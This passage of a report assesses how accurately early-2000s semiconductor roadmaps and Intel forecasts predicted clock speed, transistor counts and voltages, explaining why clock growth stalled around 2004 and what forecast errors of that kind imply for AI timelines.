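# How Well Early-2000s Hardware Roadmaps Predicted Computing Growth, and What That Implies for AI Timelines

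## What the roadmaps were and how to grade a forecast

Many AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level of ability) start from a forecast of how fast computing power will grow, because computing power is one of the main inputs to modern AI. Around 2000, the semiconductor industry, individual chip companies and a few futurists published dated forecasts of processor speed, memory per chip and which new technologies would replace the old ones over the next fifteen years or so. We can now check those forecasts against what happened. This report covers how accurate they were, why some went wrong, and how much errors of that size matter for predicting when powerful AI will arrive.

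AI forecasts sometimes rely directly on chip roadmaps. The online essay *the pace of progress 4 years later* revisits an earlier forecast about AI and hardware that based its short-term growth estimates on the industry's roadmap. The roadmap had slipped, but other gains had partly made up for it.

The industry's joint roadmap was by far the most detailed of the forecasts made around 2000, and most of this section concerns it. Chip companies announced what their own future products would do, so they had inside knowledge but also a reason to sound confident. Futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil extrapolated long-term historical trends, in some cases to a date for human-level AI.

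### Some hardware terms

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a modern chip holds billions of them. For decades manufacturers improved chips mainly by making transistors smaller. Gargini (2023) explains in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* that shrinking each side of a transistor by 30% cuts its area by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fit in the same space. Each such step is called a technology node and is named after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). On the roadmaps that length is the half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next in a tightly repeating pattern on the chip. Around 2000 the tightest patterns were in DRAM, the ordinary working memory of a computer, so the roadmaps named each node after DRAM's half-pitch. The successive nodes were 130, 90, 65, 45, 32 and 22 nanometres.

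Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) notes that Gordon Moore first described the trend in 1965, only five years after the first integrated circuit was built. The introduction to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (ITRS, 2001) gives the doubling time as 18 months, while the 2011 edition (ITRS, 2011) gives it as roughly 24. Over fifteen years, the transistor count would grow by a factor of 1,024 at the faster pace and about 181 at the slower one, so two forecasts based on "Moore's law" can differ by more than a factor of five.

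Clock speed is the number of timing cycles a processor runs per second, measured in gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles per second). A processor does one step of its work each cycle, so for a long time a faster clock meant a faster computer. AI researchers more often use FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point) a machine performs per second. FLOP/s includes the work of every part of a chip running at once, which clock speed doesn't measure. Forecasters now use FLOP/s the way earlier forecasters used gigahertz. For instance, the model in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* predicts that GPUs (graphics processors, the chips behind most AI) will stop improving roughly between 2027 and 2035, at a peak of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, when transistors can shrink no further.

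Under Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues described in 1974, transistors run faster as they shrink, while the chip's power per unit of area stays constant. This holds only if voltage falls along with transistor size, and in the 2000s voltage stopped falling fast enough.

### The industry's shared plan

The roadmap began as an American response to Japanese competition. In 1987 US chip makers and the federal government set up a research consortium, SEMATECH. According to Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps*, its planners held the first roadmap workshops in 1987 and 1988. In the early 1990s the industry's trade association took over the work, through a committee led by Gordon Moore, by then chairman of Intel. In November 1992 about 200 people met for three days in Irving, Texas, to agree on a plan for the next fifteen years. The meeting produced the first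 National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS), and new editions followed in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 the Americans invited the industry associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and together they produced the first full International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) in 1999.

By 2001 the roadmap had 839 volunteer contributors, a little over half of them from chip makers and most of the rest from equipment suppliers, universities and research institutes. They were divided into twelve working groups, each of which wrote a chapter on one part of chipmaking, such as printing the patterns, wiring the transistors together, testing or packaging. Full editions came out in odd years and corrections to the tables in even years. The core of every edition was its tables, which had a row for each requirement and a column for each year, up to fifteen years ahead.

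Each table cell had a colour. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow meant that they knew of one, and red meant that nobody knew of one that a factory could use. Engineers called a red cell a "red brick" and a column full of them the "Red Brick Wall". The 2001 ITRS distinguished two kinds of red cell. Some held values that the contributors expected the industry to reach eventually, perhaps late. Others held values that they expected it never to reach, because progress would end or some workaround would make the number irrelevant. The tables used the same red for both, which makes the forecasts harder to grade.

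The roadmap dates each technology by its "year of production", the year in which a leading manufacturer ships 10,000 units a month and a second manufacturer follows within three months. Its dates therefore describe the industry's leading manufacturers. A grader who compared them with the average factory, or with the average computer in use, would wrongly conclude that the technology arrived late.

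### Targets and forecasts

Competing chip makers published a common schedule because a new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals, measuring tools and design software, all in the same year. Without a shared date, a supplier might finish three years before it has any customers, or finish late and delay everyone else. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes the roadmap as a way for chip makers and their suppliers to agree on timing and to find the likely "showstoppers" early enough to fund research on them. US law gave registered research consortia limited immunity from antitrust suits, without which such an agreement might have been hard to defend.

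A roadmap of this sort affects the progress it forecasts. In 1992 SEMATECH set out to shorten the gap between nodes from three years to two, but the 1994 roadmap still assumed three. It placed the 250 nm node in 1998, the 180 nm node in 2001 and the 130 nm node in 2004, and the industry reached them in 1997, 1999 and 2001. Flamm credits this acceleration partly to coordination and partly to global competition, which seem hard to separate. Once the pace had quickened, no firm could safely slow down, because its rivals might not. The ITRS noted in 2001 that companies treated its figures as targets to beat, which quickly made parts of the roadmap obsolete.

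Other pressures made the numbers more optimistic. The committee in charge wrote the top-level tables first, assuming the historical pace would continue, partly to counter the working groups' tendency to be conservative about their own specialities. Spencer and Seidel recall that many experts doubted the 1994 assumption of another fifteen years of Moore's law. The assumption stayed because nobody could agree on a rule for projecting a slower pace.

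Clock speed is the clearest example. Andrew Kahng, an engineer who worked on the roadmaps for more than 17 years, describes it in a footnote to *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013). In 2007, when the clock speeds of actual products were already visibly flattening, the design group cut its assumed growth in processor clock speed to 8% a year. The group considered assuming no growth but rejected the idea because it would stall innovation in devices and circuits that other products needed. A number chosen for that reason is a target, even if it is listed by year like a forecast.

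The ITRS described its roadmap both as a set of challenges and as a prediction. In 2001 it said its requirements were written "in the spirit of a challenge" and warned that treating every number as "on the road to sure implementation" would be "a serious mistake". The 2011 edition kept that warning and added that red numbers are "only meant as warnings" and do not count even as targets. Yet according to the 2001 foreword, the document "predicts the main trends in the semiconductor industry", and the notes to the tables call the dates best current estimates. Kahng's lecture slides, *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), list "'Requirement' vs. 'Prediction'" among the roadmap's unresolved tensions. In 2016 the ITRS became the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which describes itself as "a set of predictions".

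At least one earlier attempt to grade the roadmaps failed to resolve this ambiguity. The online comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* found the clock figures in the editions up to 2005 far too high and asked industry insiders whether these were failed predictions or ambitious targets. Only Dennard addressed the point. "I cannot comment on wishful thinking vs hard facts," he replied, adding that betting against Moore's law "was often a losing game".

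It seems best to use the same arithmetic for targets and forecasts but interpret the results differently. A missed forecast means that the forecaster was wrong, while a missed target means that the industry fell short of what it wanted. Whether the roadmap's contributors were also wrong depends on the colour of the target's cell. If it was white or yellow, they wrongly believed they knew how to reach the target. If it was red, they had said that nobody knew how, and the miss supports their warning. A reader who based a date for AI on a number from a red cell still made a forecast and is responsible for its error.

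Coordination also makes hits and misses unequal as evidence. If hundreds of firms work towards a published date and meet it, that shows less foresight than an outsider would need to predict it. If they miss it by a wide margin despite that shared effort, the cause is probably something harder to overcome than bad planning.

### Ratio error, years late, never arrived

The first measure is the ratio error, which is the forecast value divided by the actual value for the same year. A ratio error of 1 is a perfect forecast. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too optimistic for quantities that improve by growing, such as speed or memory, and too cautious for those that improve by shrinking, such as feature size. For example, the 1994 roadmap forecast 180 nm for 2001, but the industry had reached 130 nm by then, a ratio error of about 1.4.

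The second measure, years late, is the year the world reached the forecast value minus the year the forecast gave. Early arrivals get a negative number, so the same 1994 roadmap scores −1, −2 and −3 on its three nodes. A forecast gets the verdict "never arrived" if its date has passed and either the technology has not reached the market or progress towards the figure has stalled. The 2001 roadmap's figure of 28.8 GHz for 2016 gets this verdict. Strictly, "never arrived" means "not by late 2026", so the verdict could change if the technology arrives later.

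The industry's lead over the 1994 roadmap grew from one year to three because the roadmap underestimated the rate of progress, and errors in a rate compound. Suppose, for example, that a chip runs at 1 GHz today and a forecaster expects clock speed to grow by 30% a year, but it actually grows by 15%.

| Years ahead | Forecast (GHz) | Actual (GHz) | Ratio error | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
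| 5 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
| 15 | 51.2 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 13.2 |

With a forecast growth rate $f$ and an actual rate $a$, the ratio error after $t$ years is

$$\left(\frac{1+f}{1+a}\right)^t$$

and the forecast value arrives late by

$$t\left(\frac{\ln(1+f)}{\ln(1+a)}-1\right)$$

years. The ratio error grows exponentially with the horizon while the lateness grows only in proportion to it. If actual growth falls to zero, the second formula breaks down and the value never arrives.

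The two measures can give very different impressions of the same mistake. At 15% annual growth, a shortfall by a factor of 3.4 takes almost nine years to make up. If the technology doubles every year, it takes less than two. This matters for AI timelines because a forecast of computing power with a large ratio error may move the predicted date only a little, while a modest ratio error in a slow-growing technology may move it by a decade.

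The choice of metric can matter even more than the size of the error. Suppose the same invented chip has four processors in year ten, each running at 4.05 GHz. The forecast was 3.4 times too high on clock speed. But for work that splits neatly into four parts, the chip delivers 16.2 billion total cycles per second against a forecast of 13.8 billion, so the forecast was about 15% too low. If the chip also costs twice as much as the old one, the forecast was 1.7 times too high on cycles per dollar. A forecaster who wrote only that "computers will be 14 times faster" could choose whichever metric gave the best grade.

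Real chips have followed a similar course. Gargini writes that processor clock speeds stalled at 5 to 6 GHz, but performance began rising again at close to its historical rate once designers turned to specialised chips such as GPUs. Node names have also stopped matching physical dimensions. By 2023 manufacturers were advertising 3 nm and 2 nm technologies, but the most advanced chips were at about 12 nm by the half-pitch definition the industry adopted in 1994. A forecast of "10 nm by 2023" would therefore look too cautious if graded by product names and too bold if graded by half-pitch.

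## Clock speed: the forecasts and the outcome

In 2001 the ITRS projected that the fastest processors would run at 28.8 GHz by 2016. The fastest desktop processor on sale in 2016 peaked at 5 GHz, and in late 2026 the record is still only about 6 GHz. The table below compares the roadmap's figures, taken from Kahng's 2002 lecture slides, with the clock speeds of the fastest mainstream processors of the same years, meaning chips that an ordinary buyer could put in a desktop computer or a small server.

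| Year | 2001 ITRS (GHz) | Fastest mainstream processor (GHz) | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.68 | 2.0 | 0.84 |
| 2004 | 3.99 | 3.8 | 1.05 |
| 2007 | 6.74 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 2026 | no figure | about 6 | – |

Young's *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (2005), a lecture by an Intel engineer, gives the actual speed for 2001. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) dates a 3.8 GHz Intel chip to November 2004 and reports that standard commercial processors had not doubled that speed ten years later. The 5 GHz chip was AMD's FX-9590, from 2013. From 2010 on, the actual speeds are peaks that one or two cores (the separate processors on a chip) reach in short bursts, so the comparison understates the forecast's error. IBM's mainframe processors ran faster, at 5.2 GHz in 2010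 and 5.5 GHz in 2012. Counting them would reduce the ratio error from 3.0 to 2.2 for 2010, but only from 5.8 to 5.2 for 2016.

The table implies average growth of about 21% a year over the fifteen years, with 32% up to 2005 and 17% after that. At the end of 2002 this forecast looked too cautious, because Intel had shipped a 3.06 GHz Pentium 4 that November and the roadmap's figure for the year was 2.3 GHz. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) reports that the 1999 edition had forecast 2.1 GHz for 2001 and 2.5 GHz for 2002, so the 2001 edition had lowered its near-term figures shortly before chip makers beat them.

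Mainstream processors fell behind the roadmap suddenly. They reached its 2004 figure of 4.0 GHz in 2011, seven years late, and its 2005 figure of 5.2 GHz in 2020, fifteen years late. They reached the 2006 figure of 5.6 GHz in 2022, sixteen years late, and have not reached the 2007 figure of 6.7 GHz or any later one.

### How the ITRS calculated the figures

The working group responsible for the clock figures derived them from the speed of transistors. A processor does its work through chains of logic gates, small circuits that each perform one elementary operation, and each clock cycle must last long enough for a signal to get through the longest chain. If that chain takes $N$ gate delays and each delay lasts a time $\tau$, the clock speed is

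$$f = \frac{1}{N\tau}$$

Engineers can therefore raise $f$ by building faster transistors, which reduces $\tau$, or by pipelining, which reduces $N$ by dividing the work into more, shorter steps.

The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) says that clock speed had historically doubled with each generation of chips, with faster transistors and deeper pipelining each contributing a factor of about 1.4. $N$ had fallen from 32 at the 180 nm node to 26 at the 130 nm node, but pipelining could not go much further. Every extra step needs a circuit to hold the intermediate result, which adds two or three gate delays, and some basic operations, such as adding two 64-bit numbers, are hard to fit into fewer than 14 to 16. The working group therefore assumed that $N$ would stop falling at 16 during the 90 nm generation. After that, clock speed would rise only as fast as transistor speed, at 17% a year.

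Kahng's slides list a basic transistor delay of 0.16 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for 2016. The gate delay in the formula is roughly 14 times as long, or 2.2 picoseconds, so a chain of 16 gates takes about 36 picoseconds. This gives the 2016 clock speed figure of about 28 GHz.

This forecast was fairly careful. On the 2001 edition's schedule of nodes, the old rule of doubling clock speed each generation would have given 54 GHz in 2016, and the working group cut that nearly in half because it correctly saw that one of the two sources of growth was ending. It was wrong about the other source, assuming that transistors would keep getting 17% faster every year and that chip makers would use the whole gain to raise clock speed, even though the group warned in the same chapter that chips built in the usual way would exceed the power limits of their packages more than twentyfold by the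 end of the roadmap.

### Intel's forecasts

Intel's public forecasts were higher still. In February 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, a senior Intel engineer who was its chief technology officer by 2002, spoke at ISSCC, the main conference on chip design. Gelsinger's *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) predicts that the microprocessor of 2010 will have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform over a trillion operations a second. The paper also cites a 1989 forecast for 2000 by Gelsinger and colleagues. The table compares both forecasts with Intel chips, the Pentium 4 for 2000 and the six-core Core i7-980X for 2010, except that the 2010 clock speed is again that of the fastest mainstream chip from any maker.

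| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, for 2000: transistors | 50 million | 42 million | 1.2 |
| 1989, for 2000: clock speed | over 250 MHz | 1.5 GHz | 0.17 |
| 1989, for 2000: instructions per second | over 750 million | 1.5 billion, at one per cycle | 0.5 |
| 2001, for 2010: transistors | 1 billion | 1.17 billion | 0.85 |
| 2001, for 2010: clock speed | 20–30 GHz | 3.9 GHz | 5.1–7.7 |
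| 2001, for 2010: operations per second | over 1 trillion | 160 billion | 6 |

Both transistor forecasts were good. The second was somewhat low, especially for the largest server chips, since Young's lecture lists a chip with 1.7 billion transistors for 2005. According to Semiconductor Engineering, Gelsinger changed his 2010 forecast in April 2002 to 30 GHz, 10 billion transistors and a trillion instructions per second. The new transistor count was more than eight times too high for the desktop chip.

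Whether the third part was right depends on what counts as an operation and what counts as a microprocessor. Each of the i7-980X's six cores could do eight single-precision floating-point operations per cycle at 3.33 GHz, for a total of 160 billion a second. Counted in instructions, as in the 2002 version, the chip managed at most about four per core per cycle, or 80 billion a second, which doubles the ratio error to about 12. Graphics chips could already do more than a trillion floating-point operations a second by 2010, and Intel's server processors reached that rate around 2014 by adding cores and doing more work in each cycle. So this part was right if graphics chips count as microprocessors and about four years late if they don't, but no microprocessor has yet reached the predicted clock speed.

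The clock forecasts missed by similar factors in opposite directions. Intel's fastest PC processor of 1989, the 486, ran at 25 MHz, so the company's forecast of 250 MHz for 2000 implied growth of about 23% a year. Actual growth was about 45%. Twelve years later, the ITRS forecast similar growth of about 21% a year, which was far too high.

Both of Intel's forecasts seem to have relied too much on the recent past. In 1989 Intel was extrapolating from twenty years of data, but clock speeds had stopped rising much in the mid-1980s. They then rose quickly when the industry switched to CMOS, a different type of transistor circuit. Gelsinger attributes a fiftyfold rise in clock speed during the 1990s to better manufacturing (about 13 times) and better processor design (about 4 times). By 2001 the recent data reflected this rapid growth. Doubling every two years from the Pentium 4's 1.5 GHz would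 have given 48 GHz in 2010, so the forecast of 20 to 30 GHz was below the trend. The paper also warned that continuing the trend would take far too much power for any practical use. But it described the 1989 forecast as a clear underestimate and presented the new one as bold in the same way, which suggests that having once been too low made Intel more comfortable with a very high number.

Two years later, LaPedus reported in *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* (2003) that Intel still expected to ship processors running at 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade. Its evidence was a set of experimental circuits, including an arithmetic unit designed for 5 GHz that reached 6 GHz in the laboratory. Building a whole processor that runs at such speeds and that customers can cool is much harder than building one fast circuit, and Intel itself named power as the main obstacle. Even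 the low end of the forecast was 2.6 times the 2010 figure of 3.9 GHz.

The plan lasted about fifteen months. In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the then-current Pentium 4, and turned to dual-core chips. In October it also dropped a 4 GHz Pentium 4 that it had already announced.

### Revisions to the roadmap

Through 2000 the ITRS assumed that clock speed would double with every generation, which means 26% a year if a generation takes three years and 41% if it takes two. The 2001 edition lowered the long-run growth forecast to 17% a year, but the next revision raised it.

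| Edition | Long-run growth per year | Figure for 2010 (GHz) | Figure for 2016 (GHz) | Ratio error for 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 17% | 11.5 | 28.8 | 5.8 |
| 2003 | 17% | 15.1 | 39.7 | 7.9 |
| 2005 | 17% | 15.1 | 39.7 | 7.9 |
| 2007 | 8% | 5.9 | 9.2 | 1.8 |

The ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) raised the clock speed forecast for 2010 by 31% and the one for 2016 by 38%. Most of the increase probably came from a change to $N$. The notes to the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005), which has the same clock figures, assume 12 gate delays per cycle from 2007 instead of 16. That change alone would raise clock speed by a third. The working group had decided in 2001 that 14 to 16 delays was a practical minimum, so the revision removed the most cautious assumption in the earlier model.

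The 2005 edition is harder to defend. It kept every 2003 figure for the years that the two tables share and extended the series to 73.1 GHz in 2020, although Intel had cancelled Tejas more than a year before the edition came out. Its figure for 2005 was 5.2 GHz, when the fastest mainstream chip ran at 3.8 GHz. The roadmap committee was still ambitious, at least about shrinking transistors. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) quotes Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, a committee member, calling the 2005 proposal "significantly more aggressive than previous versions" on several scaling measures.

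In December 2006, Naffziger (2006) opened a talk on processor design by asking why "the amazing frequency increases of the past decade" had levelled off. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) then cut its figure for 2007 from 9.3 GHz to 4.7 GHz and reduced future growth to 8% a year, citing the recent slowdown and the need to keep a chip's power within acceptable limits. Its forecast for 2020 fell from 73.1 GHz to 12.4 GHz. No desktop chip ran at 4.7 GHz in 2007, although IBM's POWER6 server processor did.

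Four years later the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2011) still described growth of at most 1.25 times per generation, or about 8% a year on a three-year cycle. By 2013 Kahng expected about 4% a year from then on, because transistor specialists had found that even their reduced targets for switching speed would make chips leak too much current. The fastest mainstream clock speed rose by about 2% a year between 2004 and 2026, so the 4% forecast was still too high, but much closer than the earlier ones.

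One of Kahng's 2002 slides included a scenario from the 2000 roadmap update that came close to the eventual outcome. Labelled "w/o Innovation", it started at 0.6 GHz in 1999 and doubled every four years until 2005, then every six years. It reaches 3.4 GHz in 2011 and 4.8 GHz in 2014, very near the true speeds. It deserves only limited credit, though, because it also puts 2005 at 1.7 GHz, less than half the real figure. Actual clock speeds rose far above the scenario until 2004, then levelled off while it caught up. Still, a forecaster who wanted a pessimistic case for the 2010s could have found one in the industry's own material, although its label made it look like a description of failure rather than a forecast.

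### Do the clock figures count as targets?

The best evidence that they do is Kahng's 2013 footnote that the working group rejected zero growth in 2007 to avoid stalling innovation elsewhere. This makes sense because other working groups used the clock figure as an input. According to the 2001 edition, the transistor specialists had treated past clock trends as requirements for how fast future transistors must switch. If the processor table had stopped at 4.7 GHz, the roadmap would have lost one of its main reasons for calling for faster transistors, and a problem specific to processors would have hurt the makers of other chips.

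The same footnote shows that keeping the number above zero depended on an assumption about chip design. A chip uses more power when its clock runs faster and when more of its transistors switch in each cycle. To let the clock rise by 8% a year within a fixed power limit, the group had to assume that designers would reduce switching by 5% a year. Kahng calls this assumption "magic, design-based". The 2011 edition included a similar assumption, a 15% reduction per generation, and described it as conservative.

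The 2007 figures were therefore at least partly targets, which explains most of their error. With zero growth, the 2007 table would have shown 4.7 GHz for 2016, within about 6% of the actual 5.0 GHz. The chosen growth rate of 8% a year roughly doubled that figure.

That explains much less about the earlier editions, whose errors were larger, because Kahng's footnote concerns a decision made in 2007. There is some sign of the same habit earlier. The ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, in its 2000 update, says that the committee considered three schedules for shrinking chips and built its main tables on the "most aggressive" one. But the 2001 clock figures came from a physical model with stated reasons for each step, and the group used that model to lower the trend, which suggests that it wasn't just looking for an ambitious number.

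Intel's forecasts are also evidence against the excuse that the roadmap's contributors knowingly inflated their clock figures to motivate suppliers. If they had, their figures would probably have been higher than chip makers' forecasts for their own products. But the roadmap's figure for 2010 was 11.5 GHz, while Intel's Gelsinger forecast 20 to 30 GHz. Intel had its own reasons to sound confident, so this isn't conclusive, but it did spend money on high-speed designs that it later cancelled. The simplest explanation is that in 2001 most of the people involved expected something like 10 GHz by 2010.

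Ambition also can't explain the 5.2 GHz that the 2005 edition gave for 2005, because a target for a year that is almost over can't motivate anyone. The figure was out of date, and the fifteen years of projected growth started from a speed that no mainstream chip had reached.

Readers outside the industry could hardly have told the two kinds of number apart. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) had called the roadmap a prediction, and Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* extends historical data with the ITRS figures for 2001 to 2016. The note under the 2007 clock table gives the slowdown and the power limit as the reasons for the cut to 8%, but does not mention the zero-growth option. Kahng's account of that option appeared six years later.

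## Why clock speeds stopped rising, and who saw it coming

Clock speeds stopped rising mainly because faster chips would have run too hot. Engineers had kept the heat manageable by lowering a chip's voltage as they shrank its transistors. By the early 2000s they could no longer lower it much, because transistors built for lower voltages leaked too much current even when switched off. Designers also ran out of ways to raise clock speeds by doing less work in each cycle. Many engineers had described these problems years before 2004, but it is hard to find anyone who concluded in public that clock speeds would level off.

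### Dennard scaling

A chip uses energy each time one of its transistors switches, because the switch charges or discharges the wires and other transistors connected to it. The power this takes is

$$P = \alpha C V^2 f$$

where $C$ is the total capacitance (how much charge the circuits hold per volt), $V$ is the supply voltage, $f$ is the clock speed and $\alpha$ is the activity, the share of the capacitance that switches in an average cycle.

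Dennard's rule is to shrink the transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. Borkar (1999), in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, works through one generation of this. Borkar ran Intel's circuit research laboratory at the time. If every length falls to 0.7 of its old value, so does the capacitance of a given circuit. The voltage also falls to 0.7, and signals get through each gate in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. The circuit's new power, as a fraction of the old, is

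$$0.7 \times 0.7^2 \times \frac{1}{0.7} = 0.49$$

The circuit's area also falls to 0.49 of its original value, so power per unit of area stays the same. A manufacturer can fit twice as many transistors on the chip and run them 43% faster without better cooling.

How much heat a smaller circuit gives off depends on its voltage. If the voltage stays constant when the circuit's area is halved, the circuit uses as much power as before, so each square centimetre of the chip gives off twice as much heat.

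Real chips never followed the rule exactly. Intel kept voltage constant until the 0.8-micron generation, around 1990, and then began to lower it. Clock speed doubled with each generation instead of rising by 43%. The ITRS estimated in 2001 that voltage had historically fallen by only 15% per generation, half of what the rule requires. At these rates, power per unit of area roughly doubled each generation (1.43 × 0.85² × 2 ≈ 2.1). According to Borkar, Intel's chips had passed the power density of a kitchen hot plate by the 0.6-micron generation, in the mid-1990s. So chips had been getting closer to their heat limits well before voltage stopped falling.

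### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate, the electrode that controls it, passes a level called the threshold voltage. The further the supply voltage is above the threshold, the more current flows and the faster the transistor switches. If engineers lower the supply voltage alone, the transistor gets slower, so they have to lower the threshold as well.

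Lowering the threshold increases subthreshold leakage, the current that flows through a transistor that is supposed to be off. An energy barrier blocks most of the electrons in a switched-off transistor, but the few with the most heat energy get over it. Lowering the threshold lowers this barrier, and the number of electrons that can cross rises exponentially as the barrier falls. Leakage increases about tenfold for each 100 millivolts (mV) taken off the threshold on a chip at 100 °C, and for each 80 mV or so at room temperature. Making the transistor smaller doesn't help, because the electrons' heat energy depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size.

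Borkar estimated how fast leakage would grow. With the threshold voltage falling by 15% a generation, leakage current per micron of transistor width would rise fivefold. Total transistor width on a chip was growing by about half each generation, so total leakage current would rise 7.5 times. After allowing for the lower supply voltage, leakage power would rise about fivefold per generation, while switching power would stay constant under Dennard scaling. A chip whose leakage power started at 1% of its switching power would reach 25% after two generations and 125% after three.

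Current also leaks in two other ways. The first is through the gate oxide, a thin insulating layer that separates the gate from the rest of the transistor. Engineers had to make this layer thinner in each generation so that the gate kept control of the current, and once it is only a few atoms thick, electrons pass through it by quantum tunnelling. The second is junction leakage, which flows from the two ends of the transistor into the silicon underneath. Manufacturers later reduced tunnelling by changing the insulating material, but this didn't remove the link between threshold voltage and subthreshold leakage.

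Differences between transistors made matters worse. Naffziger, an engineer at the chip maker AMD, explains in *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World* that a chip's slowest transistors limit its clock speed, while its smallest ones determine how much it leaks. Transistors vary more as they shrink, and Naffziger's slides show chips of the same design differing by a factor of 1.25 in top speed and more than 3 in leakage. Raising the voltage speeds up the slow transistors, but switching power rises with the square of the voltage.

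The same slides give an example of how much of a chip's power doesn't depend on clock speed. One AMD processor used about 95 watts (W) at 2.6 GHz and 1.40 volts (V), and about 32 W at 1.0 GHz and 1.10 V. If all of that power went into switching, the formula would give about 23 W at the slower setting. Leakage probably accounts for much of the extra 9 W or so, because it continues at any clock speed.

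### The voltages in the 2001 roadmap

The 2001 clock forecast depended on transistors getting 17% faster every year. The ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures and Emerging Research Devices* (2001) took that rate as its target, then adjusted the voltages, dimensions and leakage in a spreadsheet until the transistors were fast enough. Its table therefore shows what a 28.8 GHz processor would have required.

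The ITRS roadmap required the supply voltage to fall from 1.2 V in 2001 to 0.4 V in 2016, and leakage would rise a thousandfold. In 2001 a transistor carried 90,000 times as much current when on as when off, and by 2016 the ratio would be only 150. A billion of the 2016 transistors would leak about 110 W at room temperature even when idle, and more as the chip warmed up. The ITRS expected designers to avoid this by using the fastest transistors only where speed mattered most, using slower, less leaky ones elsewhere, and cutting power to idle parts of the chip.

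The chapter also covers two kinds of transistor for battery-powered devices. For these, the specialists started from a limit on leakage and accepted whatever speed resulted. Kahng's 2002 slides list the voltages for all three kinds of transistor.

| Transistor type | Supply voltage, 2001 → 2016 | Threshold voltage, 2001 → 2016 | Growth in leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High performance (desktop processors) | 1.2 → 0.4 V | 0.19 → 0.003 V | 1,000× |
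| Low operating power (laptops) | 1.2 → 0.6 V | 0.34 → 0.22 V | 100× |
| Low standby power (phones) | 1.2 → 0.9 V | 0.51 → 0.45 V | 10× |

A threshold of 0.003 V is practically zero. The table also shows that the specialists understood how a limit on leakage keeps voltage from falling, because they applied that reasoning to phones. They didn't apply it to desktop processors, which they assumed could tolerate the leakage because desktops plug into the wall.

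Desktop and server processors turned out to need much higher voltages than the first row. For 2006 the roadmap's figure was 0.9 V, while the AMD processor in Naffziger's slides needed 1.40 V at full speed. That difference alone multiplies switching power by 2.4. In 2016 processors still ran at about 1 V or more at high clock speeds, so the phone row would have been a better forecast for them than their own. At 1.0 V instead of 0.4 V, the same chip at the same clock speed needs

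$$\left(\frac{1.0}{0.4}\right)^2 = 6.25$$

times the switching power. To get back to the planned power by slowing the clock alone, its designers would have to divide 28.8 GHz by 6.25, which gives 4.6 GHz, close to the actual 5 GHz. The match is partly luck, since capacitance and activity also departed from the plan, and the ITRS had warned that the planned chip itself would exceed its power limit about twentyfold. But it does suggest that the voltage error was large enough to account for most of the clock error.

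The table's colours are no excuse for the leakage figures, because its notes describe leakage as marked yellow by 2007, which meant that manufacturers knew of a solution. The notes mention red for other requirements, such as doubling how easily current flows through the transistor by 2016.

### Shorter chains of logic

The other source of faster clocks was pipelining, which shortened the chain of gates in each cycle. Engineers measure that chain in FO4 delays, the unit of gate delay used in the 2001 clock model. One FO4 delay is the time an inverter, the simplest logic gate, takes to drive four copies of itself. This time shrinks along with the transistors, so counting FO4 delays per cycle separates gains in processor design from gains in manufacturing.

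In 2001 the ITRS put the practical minimum clock period at 14 to 16 FO4 delays. By 2005 it had lowered that estimate to 10 to 12. Below 6 to 8, a chip can't produce a clean clock signal.

Much of the limit comes from the circuits that hold each step's result until the next cycle. Suppose these take 3 FO4 delays and a designer halves the cycle from 16 delays to 8. The time left for useful work falls from 13 delays to 5, so the processor needs 2.6 times as many steps, each with its own holding circuits. These circuits also run twice as fast, so together they use more than five times as much power. Long pipelines also waste more work when the processor wrongly predicts which instructions a program will need next, because it has started more instructions that it must then discard.

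Intel lengthened its pipelines more than its competitors did. The first Pentium 4, in 2000, had 20 pipeline steps, and the 2004 version had 31. Its successor, the Core 2 of 2006, had 14. Naffziger describes this as an industry-wide retreat from "hyper-pipelining" and estimates that it roughly doubled power efficiency.

The end of shorter cycles explains only part of the slowdown in clock speeds. The 2001 forecast of 17% growth a year already allowed for it, but actual growth after 2004 was about 2% a year. Limits on power caused most of the rest. Hobbyists who cool their processors with liquid nitrogen or liquid helium have run them at more than 8 GHz, so transistors can switch faster than they do at the speeds manufacturers set, though still far short of the forecast 28.8 GHz.

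### How much power a processor can use

A desktop processor has to stay cool with a metal heat sink and a fan that customers are willing to pay for. Sources from the period give different figures for how much power that allows:

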